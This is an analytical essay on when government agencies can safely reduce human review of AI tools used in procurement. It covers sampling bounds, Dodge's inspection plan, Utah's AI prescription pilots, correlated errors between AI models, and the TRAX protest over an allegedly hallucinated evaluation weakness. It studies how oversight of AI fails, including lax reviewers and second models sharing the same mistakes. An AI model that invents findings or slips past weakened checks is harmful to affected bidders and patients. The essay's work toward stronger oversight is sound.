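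Dodge and Romig (1929), in *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, worked out how a buyer could guard against bad batches of goods "with a minimum of inspection expense". Their approach may suit an agency that can't agree on the cost of a wrongful award. The agency would set a tolerable error rate, then look for the cheapest way to stay below it. Under either approach, where a statute such as Italy's requires a human contribution to a rejection, an official still has to look at the file, even if the review costs more than it saves.

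### What a clean sample proves

Suppose an agency picks 300 files at random from those the AI has cleared, reviews them carefully and finds no mistakes. The AI may still have wrongly cleared some of the others. If it is wrong in a share *p* of the files it clears, the chance that *n* randomly chosen files are all clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians therefore use 3/*n* as the upper limit on the error rate after a clean sample, with 95% confidence. For 300 files, that limit is about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this formula, for samples of more than 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

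For 300 clean files the limit is 1%, so the AI could still be wrongly clearing 100 files in every 10,000. One mistake in the sample would raise the limit to about 1.6%, and two would raise it to 2.1%.

These limits assume that reviewers find every mistake in the files they read. If they catch only a share *s* of the mistakes, the limit for a clean sample becomes 3 ÷ (*n* × *s*). With 300 clean files, reviewers who catch half the mistakes can rule out only error rates above 2%, or 200 wrong clears in 10,000. The agency would need 600 clean files, or a more thorough review of the 300, to get back to 1%.

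The number of files checked matters much more than their share of the total. An agency that handles 10,000 files and checks one in twenty reads 500, and if it finds no errors, the error rate is probably no higher than 0.6%. An office with 200 files a year reads only ten under the same rule, and finding no errors in those ten is compatible with an error rate as high as 26%. Small offices need to check a much larger share or pool their results with other offices that use the same tool.

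How large a clean sample would justify ending the reviews altogether? The office would want the upper limit, 3 ÷ (*n* × *s*), to be below the error rate at which a review breaks even, which is *c* ÷ (*s* × *L*). The catch rate cancels out if the same kind of reviewer does both jobs, because weak reviewers make the sample less convincing and the routine reviews less valuable to the same degree. What remains is

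*n* > 3 × *L* ÷ *c*

For the small orders, that is 3 × $20,000 ÷ $45, or about 1,330 clean files. For contracts like the cleaning contract, where a mistake costs $200,000, it is more than 13,000, and most offices will never award that many. Sampling can therefore support ending review of small, frequent purchases, but almost never of large ones.

This standard is demanding and may keep some wasteful reviews going. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using a 95% limit to be cautious can backfire when the limit is used in a later calculation. Suppose the office reviews 300 small orders thoroughly enough to catch every mistake, and finds none. With the 1% limit in the break-even rule, an ordinary review is worth $120, so the office keeps reviewing. But 1% is close to the worst case. If the office had also found five mistakes in 1,000 similar test files, its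 best estimate would be five in 1,300, or 0.38%. A review would then be worth about $46, almost exactly what it costs. The paper recommends using all available information in this way, including what was known before the sample.

Combining several limits overstates the risk even further, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose five offices of equal size each find 300 clean files. No office can rule out an error rate of 1%, but concluding that the whole agency might be at 1% would be far too pessimistic, because the 1,500 clean files together put the agency's limit at 0.2%.

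### Dodge's plan for stepping review down

An agency that starts by checking every file needs a rule for when to check fewer and when to go back to checking them all. Harold Dodge, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, devised such a rule for production lines in 1943. Under his plan, as described in *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958), the inspector checks every item until a set number in a row are sound, then checks only a fraction of them. After finding a defect, the inspector returns to checking every item until the same number in a row are sound. The aim, according to Mikami's *On a Multi-Level Sampling Inspection Plan for Continuous Production* (1956), is to keep the percentage of defective items in the accepted product below some low figure.

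A contracting office could run the plan with a counter and a random number generator. Dodge would probably have approved of this simplicity. ASQ, the professional society for quality specialists, records his advice: "If you want a method or system used, keep it simple!"

Suppose the AI is wrong in 1% of files, the office requires 100 clean files in a row, and it then reads 10%. On average, people read about 173 files before they get 100 clean ones in a row. About 1,000 more files then go through, of which they read 100, before the sample turns up a mistake. They have read 273 of 1,173 files, or about 23%. The general formula is

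share checked = *f* ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) × (1 − *p*)ⁱ)

If reviewers correct every mistake in the files they read, 0.77% of files stay wrong. A fixed sample of 23% would do as well while the error rate stays at 1%. The advantage of Dodge's plan is that reviewers automatically read more files when the AI gets worse. The table shows this for reviewers who catch every mistake and for reviewers who catch half.

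| AI's error rate | Share checked, all caught | Files left wrong | Share checked, half caught | Files left wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 11% | 0.09% | 10% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 23% | 0.77% | 15.5% | 0.92% |
| 2% | 46% | 1.09% | 23% | 1.77% |
| 5% | 95% | 0.25% | 58% | 3.54% |
| 10% | almost 100% | under 0.01% | 95% | 5.25% |

With perfect reviewers, the share of files left wrong never rises above about 1.1%, however bad the AI gets. That limit made the plan attractive to manufacturers. It doesn't hold when reviewers catch only half the mistakes, because they take longer to notice that the AI has got worse and, even when they read nearly every file, they leave half of its mistakes in place. An office that used the plan with quick sign-offs couldn't rely on that limit.

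The length of the clean run also matters. An AI that is wrong in 1% of files has a 37% chance of getting any given 100 files right, so 100 clean files are weak evidence that its error rate is below 1%. Requiring 300 clean files cuts that chance to 5%, but people then read about 69% of all files. If the AI is wrong in only 0.1% of files, the same requirement means people read 13%. A long run therefore adds much less reading when the AI is very accurate than when it isn't, which seems about right.

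The harder problem may be that reviewers have a good reason to pass doubtful files. In an office that handles 30 files a month, one mistake found in the sample means more than three months of full checking for the reviewer and their colleagues. Someone outside the office should probably read the sample.

### Utah's AI prescriptions

Utah is trying a similar gradual reduction of human checks in medicine. In January 2026 the state began a pilot in which Doctronic, a health technology company, uses AI to renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the company's physicians check 250 requests for each group of drugs before the prescriptions go out, then another 1,000 afterward, and finally random samples. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second stage,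 in which the company would sample 10% of cases.

Other Utah pilots have similar stages. The Utah Department of Commerce requires Legion Health's AI, which renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs, to agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Nolla Health's AI issues new prescriptions for acne creams. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that a physician approves each prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews those for the next 500 patients daily after they are issued, and then checks a weekly sample.

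Legion's thresholds allow four disagreements in the first 250 requests and nine in the next 1,000. By the same reasoning as for a clean sample, an AI that barely passed could have a true disagreement rate of up to about 3.6% after the first stage and 1.6% after the second.

A bigger weakness is that the thresholds depend on how often physicians agree with the AI, so the less carefully they review, the sooner their review ends. Suppose the AI is wrong in 3% of requests. If the physicians notice every mistake, they agree with it 97% of the time and it stays in the first stage. If they notice only half, they agree 98.5% of the time and it moves to the next stage. A contracting office that copied this scheme would have to measure what share of the AI's mistakes its reviewers catch before treating their agreement as evidence of the AI's accuracy.

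The agreement rate also depends on what counts as agreement. In Doctronic's first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the other 9%, the first physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The rate rises to 97% if a second physician's agreement also counts. Neither rate would meet Legion's threshold. The physicians worked for Doctronic and judged each case on what the AI had gathered, so they may have missed problems it never asked about. Utah has started an independent review.

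Before the launch, Doctronic said its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026). That figure was for a different task, but a contracting office should expect a similar gap between a vendor's figure and its own results.

Utah's decision to count each group of medicines separately is worth copying. Deseret News reported in April that the AI had to renew at least 250 prescriptions in each of nine drug classes before it could leave the first stage, or at least 2,250 in total. According to Nonalgorithmic, it completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests from January to September. With a single combined count, it could have moved on much sooner by renewing mostly a few common drugs. In procurement, a hundred clean orders for office paper similarly give little assurance about software licences. Some rare types of purchase might never leave full review, but there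 are few enough of those files for people to read them.

Utah's stages differ from Dodge's plan in how full review is restored. In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot. In *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), the Utah Division of Professional Licensing refused because a physician was still reviewing every refill, and noted that the state could modify or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. That reason was fair in the first stage, but it will not apply in the last, when physicians no longer review every refill. A return to full review would then depend on officials choosing to use their power, as it did in Michigan, whereas under Dodge's plan a single mistake triggers it.

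Nonalgorithmic reports 13 renewals flagged for safety concerns on which both physicians disagreed with the AI. If all 13 were among the fewer than 600 that the AI completed, the rate was above 2%. At that rate, any given 100 renewals would have at most about a one-in-nine chance of including no such case, so under Dodge's plan, with a sample of one in ten, physicians would have read at least about half of all renewals.

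### Second reviewers and second models

An agency can also have two reviewers check the same file. If each independently catches 80% of mistakes, together they miss 20% of 20%, or 4%. But the second reviewer often reads the same documents, knows the same rules and searches the same databases. Two reviewers who searched for the re-formed cleaning company by name and number would both clear it. If the second reviewer catches only 20% of what the first one missed, together they miss 16%.

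The second review pays for itself when

*p* × (1 − *s*₁) × *s*₂ × *L* > *c*

where *s*₁ is the first reviewer's catch rate and *s*₂ is the share of the remaining mistakes that the second reviewer catches. On the small orders, a first reviewer with a catch rate of 60% leaves 0.2% of files wrong. If the second reviewer catches 20% of those mistakes, the extra layer is worth $8 a file, and even at 60% it is worth only $24, against a cost of $45. Where a mistake costs $200,000, the same layer is worth $80 or $240. This supports removing second reviews from small purchases and keeping them for large ones, especially if the second reviewer looks at something the first did not.

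A second AI model costs far less than a second official, so an agency might use one to check the first model's work and drop the human review. But the second model can catch only the mistakes it doesn't make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, so that good models wouldn't look similar just because they were usually right. Errors were correlated, and substantially more so between models that were accurate, came from the same developer or had the same base architecture. If an agency buys better models, their remaining mistakes may therefore be more alike.

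Switching to a different kind of AI may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, a cheaper and faster type of AI judge, on scoring work against written criteria, a task close to a compliance check. The language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of one decision model, even at high effort and when their instructions warned against the kind of literal reading that might have caused them. A second decision model, from another vendor, also made correlated errors on six of seven sets of graded work. Passing cases from one judge to another brought only small gains.

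The paper doesn't establish why this happens. The judges may have developed similar habits in training, or all applied the criteria too literally. The human graders may also have followed unwritten conventions, or disagreed among themselves, in which case some of the "errors" were the graders' own. Two decision models are also too few to represent the type. Still, unwritten conventions are common in contracting offices, and a second model can't take them into account unless someone writes them down.

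An agency can end human review too soon under the break-even rule if it wrongly assumes that two models make independent mistakes. Suppose the first AI wrongly clears 0.5% of the small orders and the agency expects a second model to catch 80% of those mistakes. Only 0.1% of files would still be wrong, so a human review would be worth $12 and ending it would save money. If the second model catches only 10%, then 0.45% of files are still wrong and the review is worth $54, so the agency should have kept it.

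The second model may still be worth running. Catching 10% of the first model's mistakes saves $10 a file, and the check might cost a few cents a file. Reviewing its false flags would add 90 cents a file if it wrongly flagged 2% of files and each flag took $45 of a specialist's time. But the agency shouldn't treat a pass from both models as strong evidence that a file is clean. It can measure how much the second model adds by running it on files that the first is known to have got wrong. The agency would probably gain more from a checker with different information, such as a script that compares owners and addresses across company registers.

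### Bidders who adapt, rare losses and new versions

Dodge's guarantee relies on what statisticians call control. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control* (Derman, Johns and Lieberman) defines this as every item having the same chance of being defective, independently of the others. A machine that stamps out telephone parts may come close to that, but bidders can learn how an agency checks and change what they submit. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that without control the plan still guarantees a limit, but a different one.

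Suppose every wrong file arrives while the office is reading only 10% of files. On average, nine wrong files get through before the office samples one, and it then reads 100 clean files before returning to 10%. Nine of the 110 files are therefore wrong after review, or about 8%, compared with a ceiling of 1.1% when the process is under control. This assumes that reviewers catch every error in the files they read. Real bidders could hardly coordinate so well, but an agency has good reason not to reveal whether it is reading every file or only a sample.

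A bidder may also weigh the chance of being caught. If hiding a breach is worth $50,000, the office reads 10% of files and reviewers catch half the breaches in them, that chance is 5%. Cheating then pays on average unless the penalty exceeds $950,000. Debarment might cost an established company that much, but it costs little to one that can re-form under another name. The break-even rule counts only the mistakes that reviewers find. It leaves out the breaches that bidders never attempt because someone might read the file, so it understates the value of review wherever bidders can cheat.

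Random samples of ordinary files also can't show how an AI would handle someone trying to fool it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reports that outside testers who tried to misuse Doctronic's system found potential vulnerabilities. The office concluded that the safeguards made harm unlikely for typical users, but that is less reassuring in procurement, where some bidders forge documents. An agency therefore needs to test whether its tool can be fooled, as well as sample its results.

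Rare, very large losses can lead an office to a different error, which is to set *L* far too low. Suppose one file in 10,000 contains a mistake that will cost $2 million. That adds an average of $200 a file to the expected loss. A review that catches 60% of mistakes is then worth an extra $120 a file, twice the $60 calculated for the small orders. But a sample of 300 files has only a 3% chance of including such a file, and an office could easily go several years without seeing one. It should therefore estimate *L* from losses across many agencies instead of from its own past mistakes. It should also pick out the files where a very large loss is possible, so that someone reads all of them.

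A model update can also make old samples useless. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher quoted by TechTarget on the Utah pilot, warned that vendors may significantly change an AI tool after its adoption without the scrutiny it got at the start. If a vendor updates its model every three months and an office handles 100 files a month, the office would have to read every file to complete a sample of 300 before the next update.

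The agency can avoid some of this work by running the new version on the 300 files it has already read, for which it knows the right answers, and having people look only at the results that changed. If the new version does no worse, the agency has reasonable evidence that it will do no worse on similar files, though not on new kinds of purchase or under rules that have changed since. The agency could then restart Dodge's count with a shorter clean run than it required the first time. The contract with the vendor would have to require notice of each update and let the agency keep using the old version until the test is finished.

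## Who answers for a mistake when a review layer is removed

An office may be able to show that reviewing its small orders costs more than it saves, but a bidder that loses a contract because of an error in an unreviewed check will still want someone to answer for it. Suppose nobody confirms the completeness checks any more, and the AI rejects the second cleaning bidder for omitting a certification that was in its files. The company will ask who decided this, on what grounds, and whether anyone can correct it before the award.

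Accountability for a check has five parts: a named person with authority over the decision, a record that explains it, notice to the people it affects (including that software did the checking), a body that can reverse it, and consequences for whoever is at fault for a mistake. Those consequences give them a reason to prevent the next one.

When an agency removes a review layer, a named person is usually still responsible for the award. The contracting officer signs it and answers for it in law, even if no official has opened the losing bids. The agency is more likely to lose the record that the review produced and the chance to reverse a mistake cheaply before the award.

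| Layer removed | What it added to accountability | What could replace it |
|---|---|---|
| Contract specialist's check | Notes of what someone looked at and when | An automatic record of each check, and an official who answers for the tool |
| Contracting officer's second review | A signature from someone who knew the file | Test results that the officer sees before relying on the tool |
| Legal or policy review | Someone outside the buying office who could object before the award | Power for the tool's overseer to hold an award |
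| Review board | Written objections, and a comparison with other purchases | Regular study of the tool's mistakes across all purchases |

Several layers of review can also blur accountability. When two offices share a check, as they did with Interior's product codes, each can assume the other has done it properly and blame the other if something goes wrong. Leaving the check to one office could make it clearer who answers for it, if that office has the time and information to do it.

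### The White Sands award

The best-known dispute over AI in a US contract award concerns White Sands Missile Range, an Army test site in New Mexico. In May 2025 the Army asked for bids to support weapons and sensor testing there. It received three and chose Southwest Range Services, which already held the contract, at an evaluated price of about $449.4 million. TRAX International bid about $420 million, roughly 6.5% less. The Army had announced that quality would count for significantly more than price.

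The table gives the Army's findings on the two bids, from GAO's *TRAX International Corporation* (2026). A strength is a feature that evaluators think would benefit the agency, and a weakness is a flaw that makes poor performance more likely.

| | TRAX | Southwest Range |
|---|---|---|
| Management and staffing | 1 significant strength, 2 strengths | 2 significant strengths, 4 strengths |
| Continuity of operations | 2 strengths, 1 weakness | 3 significant strengths |
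| Past performance | Substantial confidence | Substantial confidence |
| Evaluated price | $419,992,258 | $449,372,096 |

The dispute over AI is about the one weakness the Army assigned TRAX, which was for planning to reassign existing staff by mirroring the range's own organisational structure. TRAX replied that its proposal referred to "mirroring" only once, in a different section, and that the relevant section described no such plan. The Army conceded that it had "errantly assigned" the weakness but called this a "harmless error" that had not affected TRAX's chance of winning.

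In May 2026 GAO agreed that the mistake had not prejudiced TRAX and denied the protest. (The phrase "harmless error", which news reports have credited to GAO, is the Army's.) GAO requires a protester to show that it would have had a substantial chance of winning without the agency's mistake. It gave two reasons why TRAX had not shown this. The source selection authority listed the weakness but did not mention it when explaining why Southwest Range's bid was better, and continuity of operations counted for significantly less than management and staffing. Even without the weakness, Southwest Range had five significant strengths to TRAX's one. But the Army also rated TRAX "good" on continuity and Southwest Range "outstanding", and neither of GAO's reasons addresses whether the mistaken weakness had lowered TRAX's rating.

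GAO's decision does not mention AI. TRAX alleged that the Army had used it in a complaint to the Court of Federal Claims in late July 2026, which asked the court to order a new evaluation. According to Washington Technology's *Contractor alleges Army inappropriately used AI to make $450M contract award*, the company called the weakness a "classic AI hallucination" and said it contained invented references to the proposal that nobody on the evaluation board had checked. TRAX argued that removing the weakness could reasonably have changed the result, given the $29.4 million price gap.

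The Army declined to comment on the lawsuit. It has said that the source selection authority did not use AI to evaluate proposals, according to Federal News Network's *Lawsuit over Army’s use of AI in contract award could increase transparency*. TRAX says the Army "refused to say" whether the evaluation board used it. No ruling had been reported by early December 2026.

The Army therefore made a mistake, but it hasn't been established that an AI system caused it or that nobody checked. The proposal did contain the word "mirroring", so a tired evaluator who mixed up two sections could have made the same error. TRAX also makes a broader argument, that the source selection authority simply adopted the board's findings and that the record doesn't show whether a person or a tool identified Southwest Range's strengths. If a tool did, the comparison that makes the weakness look harmless may be unreliable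 too. GAO discussed three of the disputed strengths in detail and found support for each in the proposals, so those three were probably not invented, but this doesn't establish that a person decided how much they mattered.

The Army kept a much better record of another check in the same competition. TRAX had alleged a conflict of interest because Southwest Range might have to test electronic equipment made by its own affiliates. The Army assigned a contracting officer to investigate. She obtained sworn statements from two company officers and a list of the affiliates' deliveries to the Defense Department, and asked testing staff whether any of those products had come through the range. She concluded that there was no conflict, and GAO found no clear evidence that her investigation was unreasonable. TRAX knew who had reached that conclusion and on what evidence. By contrast, TRAX says the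 Army never explained how the mistaken weakness happened.

GAO's test makes sense for deciding who gets a contract, since otherwise any small mistake could reopen a $450 million award. But it does not require the agency to find the cause of a mistake. If an AI tool did confuse two sections of TRAX's proposal, it may have done the same in other competitions, and a decision about one award does not require the Army to check. An agency that relies on oversight of the whole system would have to investigate every mistake it concedes, including harmless ones.

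### The Salient CRGT protest

An earlier protester made a similar allegation with less success. Salient CRGT bid $550 million for an order from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency and lost to Omni Fed, whose order is worth $472 million. Bloomberg Government's *Omni Fed to Proceed With $472 Million IT Order From DOD Agency* (2026) reports that Salient challenged Omni Fed's experience rating and staffing approach, and alleged that the agency had used AI instead of its own evaluators.

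GAO denied the protest in *Salient CRGT, Inc* on 5 January 2026. It treated the AI allegation as abandoned, so it never decided whether the agency had used AI or whether doing so would have been wrong. The company may have lacked evidence for the allegation, or may have had better arguments to pursue.

### How agencies label their procurement AI

A bidder might learn about an agency's tools from its published inventory of AI uses. Any use the agency labels "high-impact" must have testing, human oversight and a way to appeal. In the civilian agencies' 2026 inventories, Timm counted more than 50 uses of generative AI, AI agents or language processing in procurement or administrative work. The agencies had labelled only one of them high-impact, a Veterans Affairs tool for "claims adjudication and financial decision-making", which may have little to do with choosing contractors.

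The unlabelled uses include the Energy Department's "AI for Vendor Compliance" and a tool at the Department of Health and Human Services that helps draft technical evaluations. Timm thinks agencies are avoiding the label for administrative convenience. His figure is one lawyer's count and includes administrative tools that may never affect a bidder. Agencies can also reasonably argue that contract awards fall outside the interests the label protects, or that a tool isn't the principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews its work.

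An agency that removes a review layer can no longer rely on the argument about independent review. Once nobody confirms a completeness tool's rejections, the tool's result becomes the main basis for them. The agency should therefore reconsider the label whenever it buys a new tool or changes who reviews a tool's work.

Veterans Affairs gave a weaker reason for not labelling its chatbot, VA GPT. According to Timm, the department's inspector general reported in June 2026 that its leaders had "equated use of AI chat tools to using a search engine", and called the analogy flawed. A search engine returns documents for the user to read, while a chatbot may summarise a bid and leave something out. The inspector general was reviewing clinical uses, where the risk to patients is obvious, so the report doesn't settle whether the department's procurement uses need the label. Timm also writes that Veterans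 Affairs advertises "automated compliance checks" but had no independent review, ongoing monitoring or operator training for them. Those gaps matter more than the label, because without monitoring the department has no regular way to find out how often the checks are wrong.

A month earlier, the Agriculture Department's inspector general had reported inadequate controls over AI uses that the department had already approved. The inspector general also warned that poor inventories increased the risk of "shadow AI", the use by staff of AI tools their agency hasn't approved. For example, a contract specialist might paste two bids into a public chatbot. The agency would then have a signed evaluation but no record of the tool. An official who believed a colleague had written the evaluation would have no reason to check it for the errors AI tends to make.

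### Protests as a replacement for review

An agency that cuts review layers can't count on losing bidders to get all its mistakes corrected. A wrongly rejected bidder must learn why it lost, suspect the reason is wrong, decide to protest and win, and some cases drop out at each step. If half of wrongly rejected bidders learned the reason, a fifth of those protested and half of the protesters got relief, protests would correct 5% of the wrongful rejections. The first two of these three rates are invented, so the 5% is only illustrative.

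Crowell & Moring's *2025 GAO Bid Protest Annual Report* (2025) found that 52% of protests in fiscal 2025 brought the bidder some relief, a measure known as the effectiveness rate. Jenner & Block's *Annual GAO Bid Protest Statistics* reports that GAO decided 380 cases on the merits that year and sustained 53 of them, or about 14%. Agencies often correct a problem voluntarily before GAO rules. This can end the case before the agency has publicly explained how the mistake happened, so other bidders may learn nothing from it.

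Few awards reach GAO. It received 1,688 protests in fiscal 2025, the year before the one covered by its latest annual report. Interior alone classified nearly twice that many purchases a year under its three catch-all product codes. Filings at GAO have fallen by 39% since 2016. Smalley, in *Evaluating contract bids with AI?*, calls the decline a trend to celebrate because protests delay work and cost money. That is reasonable if agencies are making fewer mistakes, but filings would also fall if bidders found it harder to detect mistakes or afford a challenge.

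Challenges may become more expensive. Congress included a "loser pays" provision in the 2026 defence authorisation act. Washington Technology's *Bid protest system working as intended, GAO data shows* (2025) describes the provision as imposing financial penalties on unsuccessful protesters in certain circumstances, and finds no wave of frivolous protests in GAO's figures. Where the provision applied, it would be hardest on a company that suspected an AI error but couldn't prove it without seeing the agency's records.

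Bidders also have trouble telling whether an agency used AI. *Shadow AI in Government Contract Proposal Evaluations* (National Law Review, 2026) advises contractors to look for clues in the debriefing, the explanation an agency gives a losing bidder. These clues include misstated facts, repeated phrases such as "lacks sufficient detail", and criticisms unrelated to the announced criteria. Human evaluators produce all of these too. Suppose evaluators use AI in one evaluation in five, and a factual error appears in 10% of those evaluations and 5% of the others. Only a third of the evaluations with an error would have involved AI. A misstated fact is therefore weak evidence of AI use, though it is still a good reason to ask how the agency did the evaluation.

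A bidder with a complex proposal may not need to prove that AI was involved, because it can challenge the agency's explanation of its evaluation instead. In January 2026 the Court of Federal Claims blocked an Army order after a protest by Eleit Technology, in which nobody alleged the use of AI. Perry (2026) reports in *COFC Reminds Army to Sufficiently Document its Technical Evaluation* that the Army didn't explain its evaluation well enough for the court to review it. PubKGroup's *The Government Is Evaluating Bids with LLMs* predicts that the first successful protest over AI will probably succeed for the same reason. It argues that an agency can't make up for an inadequate explanation with the model's own "thinking" text.

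Court review of an agency's written reasons works less well for routine checks. An agency needs several pages to explain why one staffing plan is better than another, and a court can see when that explanation is missing. Rejecting a bid for a missing form takes only one sentence, which looks complete even when it is false. The bidder can disprove it only by showing that the form was in the files the agency received.

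A lawsuit may at least produce more information than a debriefing. Ira Rushing, a lawyer at Tully Rinckey, told Federal News Network that if TRAX survives a motion to dismiss, it could use discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, to find out how the Army used AI. He also said that agencies now have to prove a person meaningfully reviewed whatever AI produced. That seems too optimistic for bidders, because at GAO TRAX had to show a substantial chance of winning, even after the Army had admitted its mistake.

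Protests are an even weaker check on false clears. A rejected bidder knows its own documents and may be able to prove that it met a rule. But if the AI clears the re-formed cleaning company, the honest company that came second has probably never seen the winner's ownership records and may not think to ask about them.

### Calls for a federal rule on AI in bid evaluation

On 27 October 2026, Federal News Network reported that industry and legal experts were urging the FAR Council to set standards for AI in federal procurement. The comment period on the new Part 15, which covers larger competitions, had closed eight days earlier. Commenting separately on the TRAX case, Alan Chvotkin, a lawyer at Protorae Law, said he hoped solicitations would disclose whether and where an agency would use AI. He also wanted agencies to say what people had done to validate its recommendations. He distinguished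 between AI that checks compliance and AI that evaluates proposals, because a bidder might respond differently to each.

One argument for a rule is that when an agency hides or discards a tool's output, bidders can't point to a specific duty it has breached. OMB's memo doesn't fill that gap, since bidders can't enforce it. The government also asks more of its suppliers than of itself. In June 2026, GSA proposed a clause that Timm says would impose costly disclosure duties on contractors that use generative AI but wouldn't require GSA to disclose its own use. *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) reports that the final language would take effect on 19 October and included some changes that industry groups had requested.

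There are also good arguments against a rule. Existing law already applies to badly explained awards, as Eleit's case shows, whether software or people are at fault. The FAR overhaul is meant to remove rules, so a new one would have to count as essential unless Congress required it. A rule written for today's chatbots might not fit the agents that replace them.

Disclosure could also become an empty formality. If every solicitation warned that the agency "may use AI", bidders would learn almost nothing from it, and agencies would add the warning even where they had no plans to use AI. Omitting it could give losing bidders another ground for protest, although GAO would reject those protests under its test if the omission made no difference. Heavy paperwork for approved tools might push busy evaluators towards unapproved ones.

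These objections are strongest against a rule that lists permitted and forbidden uses, or that requires only a general warning. They are much weaker against a short duty to keep the tool's output and give a rejected bidder the part about its own bid. This duty would apply to any type of model, and it would cover routine rejections, where existing law is weakest. The FAR Council could add it to the new Part 15, but the cleaning contract and other small purchases follow different procedures, so it would have to be added to those too.

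A post on the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog argues that agencies and courts need at least some information about how a model was trained. The post is about using AI to write regulations, where a model's leanings could affect a whole policy. When a tool flags a missing certification, a list of the files it searched would be far more useful to the bidder than information about its training.

### The minimum record for a check nobody reviewed

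Smalley asks whether an agency could, without advance notice, produce a record of a decision it made six months ago, explain the reasons and offer the affected person a way to contest it. This is a sensible test, even though he works for Seekr, which sells AI to defence agencies, and so has an interest in agencies buying systems that keep good records.

For a routine check, five entries would be enough to pass that test. The example is the second cleaning bidder, which the AI rejected for leaving out a certification.

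| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool version | Completeness checker 3.1, run on 4 May at 10:12 |
| Rule applied | The paragraph of the solicitation that requires the certification, as amended on 20 April |
| Source passage | The 13 files received and searched; no certification found |
| Responsible official | The head of contracting, who approved this check to run without review and can suspend it |
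| Route to correction | A named contact who replies within two working days; no award until then |

The company can answer this quickly because it submitted 14 files and the agency's list has 13, so one never reached the tool. The contact opens the missing file, finds the certification and restores the bid. If the agency had told the company only that its bid was incomplete, both sides might have spent weeks arguing about whether the certification existed.

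Citing the exact source passage can also help settle a complaint in the agency's favour. TRAX complained to GAO that the Army had credited Southwest Range with promising to keep 100% of the existing workforce, when it had promised only 97%. GAO checked the pages and found that one committed the company to trying to keep everyone, while the 97% on another referred to its record when the previous contract began in 2019. The Army's credit was right, but it would have been harder to defend if the evaluation had not given a page number.

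When a check finds nothing wrong, there is often no passage to cite, so the record has to list what the tool searched, including searches that returned nothing. For the re-formed cleaning company, the record would list a search by name and number but none by owner or address. The official responsible for the tool could then see that the check was too narrow.

The official who decided that the check could run without review should answer for its mistakes, because that person can test the tool, change it or switch it off. The contracting officer still answers for the award, but it would be unfair to discipline them for missing a certification in a file the agency had told them not to open, unless they had ignored a warning. The official in charge of the tool should face consequences for skipping tests or leaving a known fault in place, and much lighter ones for a rare mistake in a properly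 tested tool.

A company whose bid is wrongly rejected has to be able to reach someone who can delay the award. Before the award, restoring the bid may take an afternoon. Afterwards, the agency may have to stop the work and repeat part of the evaluation, and the company may need a lawyer to get the agency to do so. An agency could therefore send each rejected bidder its record automatically and wait two working days before signing the contract. For the cleaning contract, with six bidders, this would take very little of anyone's time.
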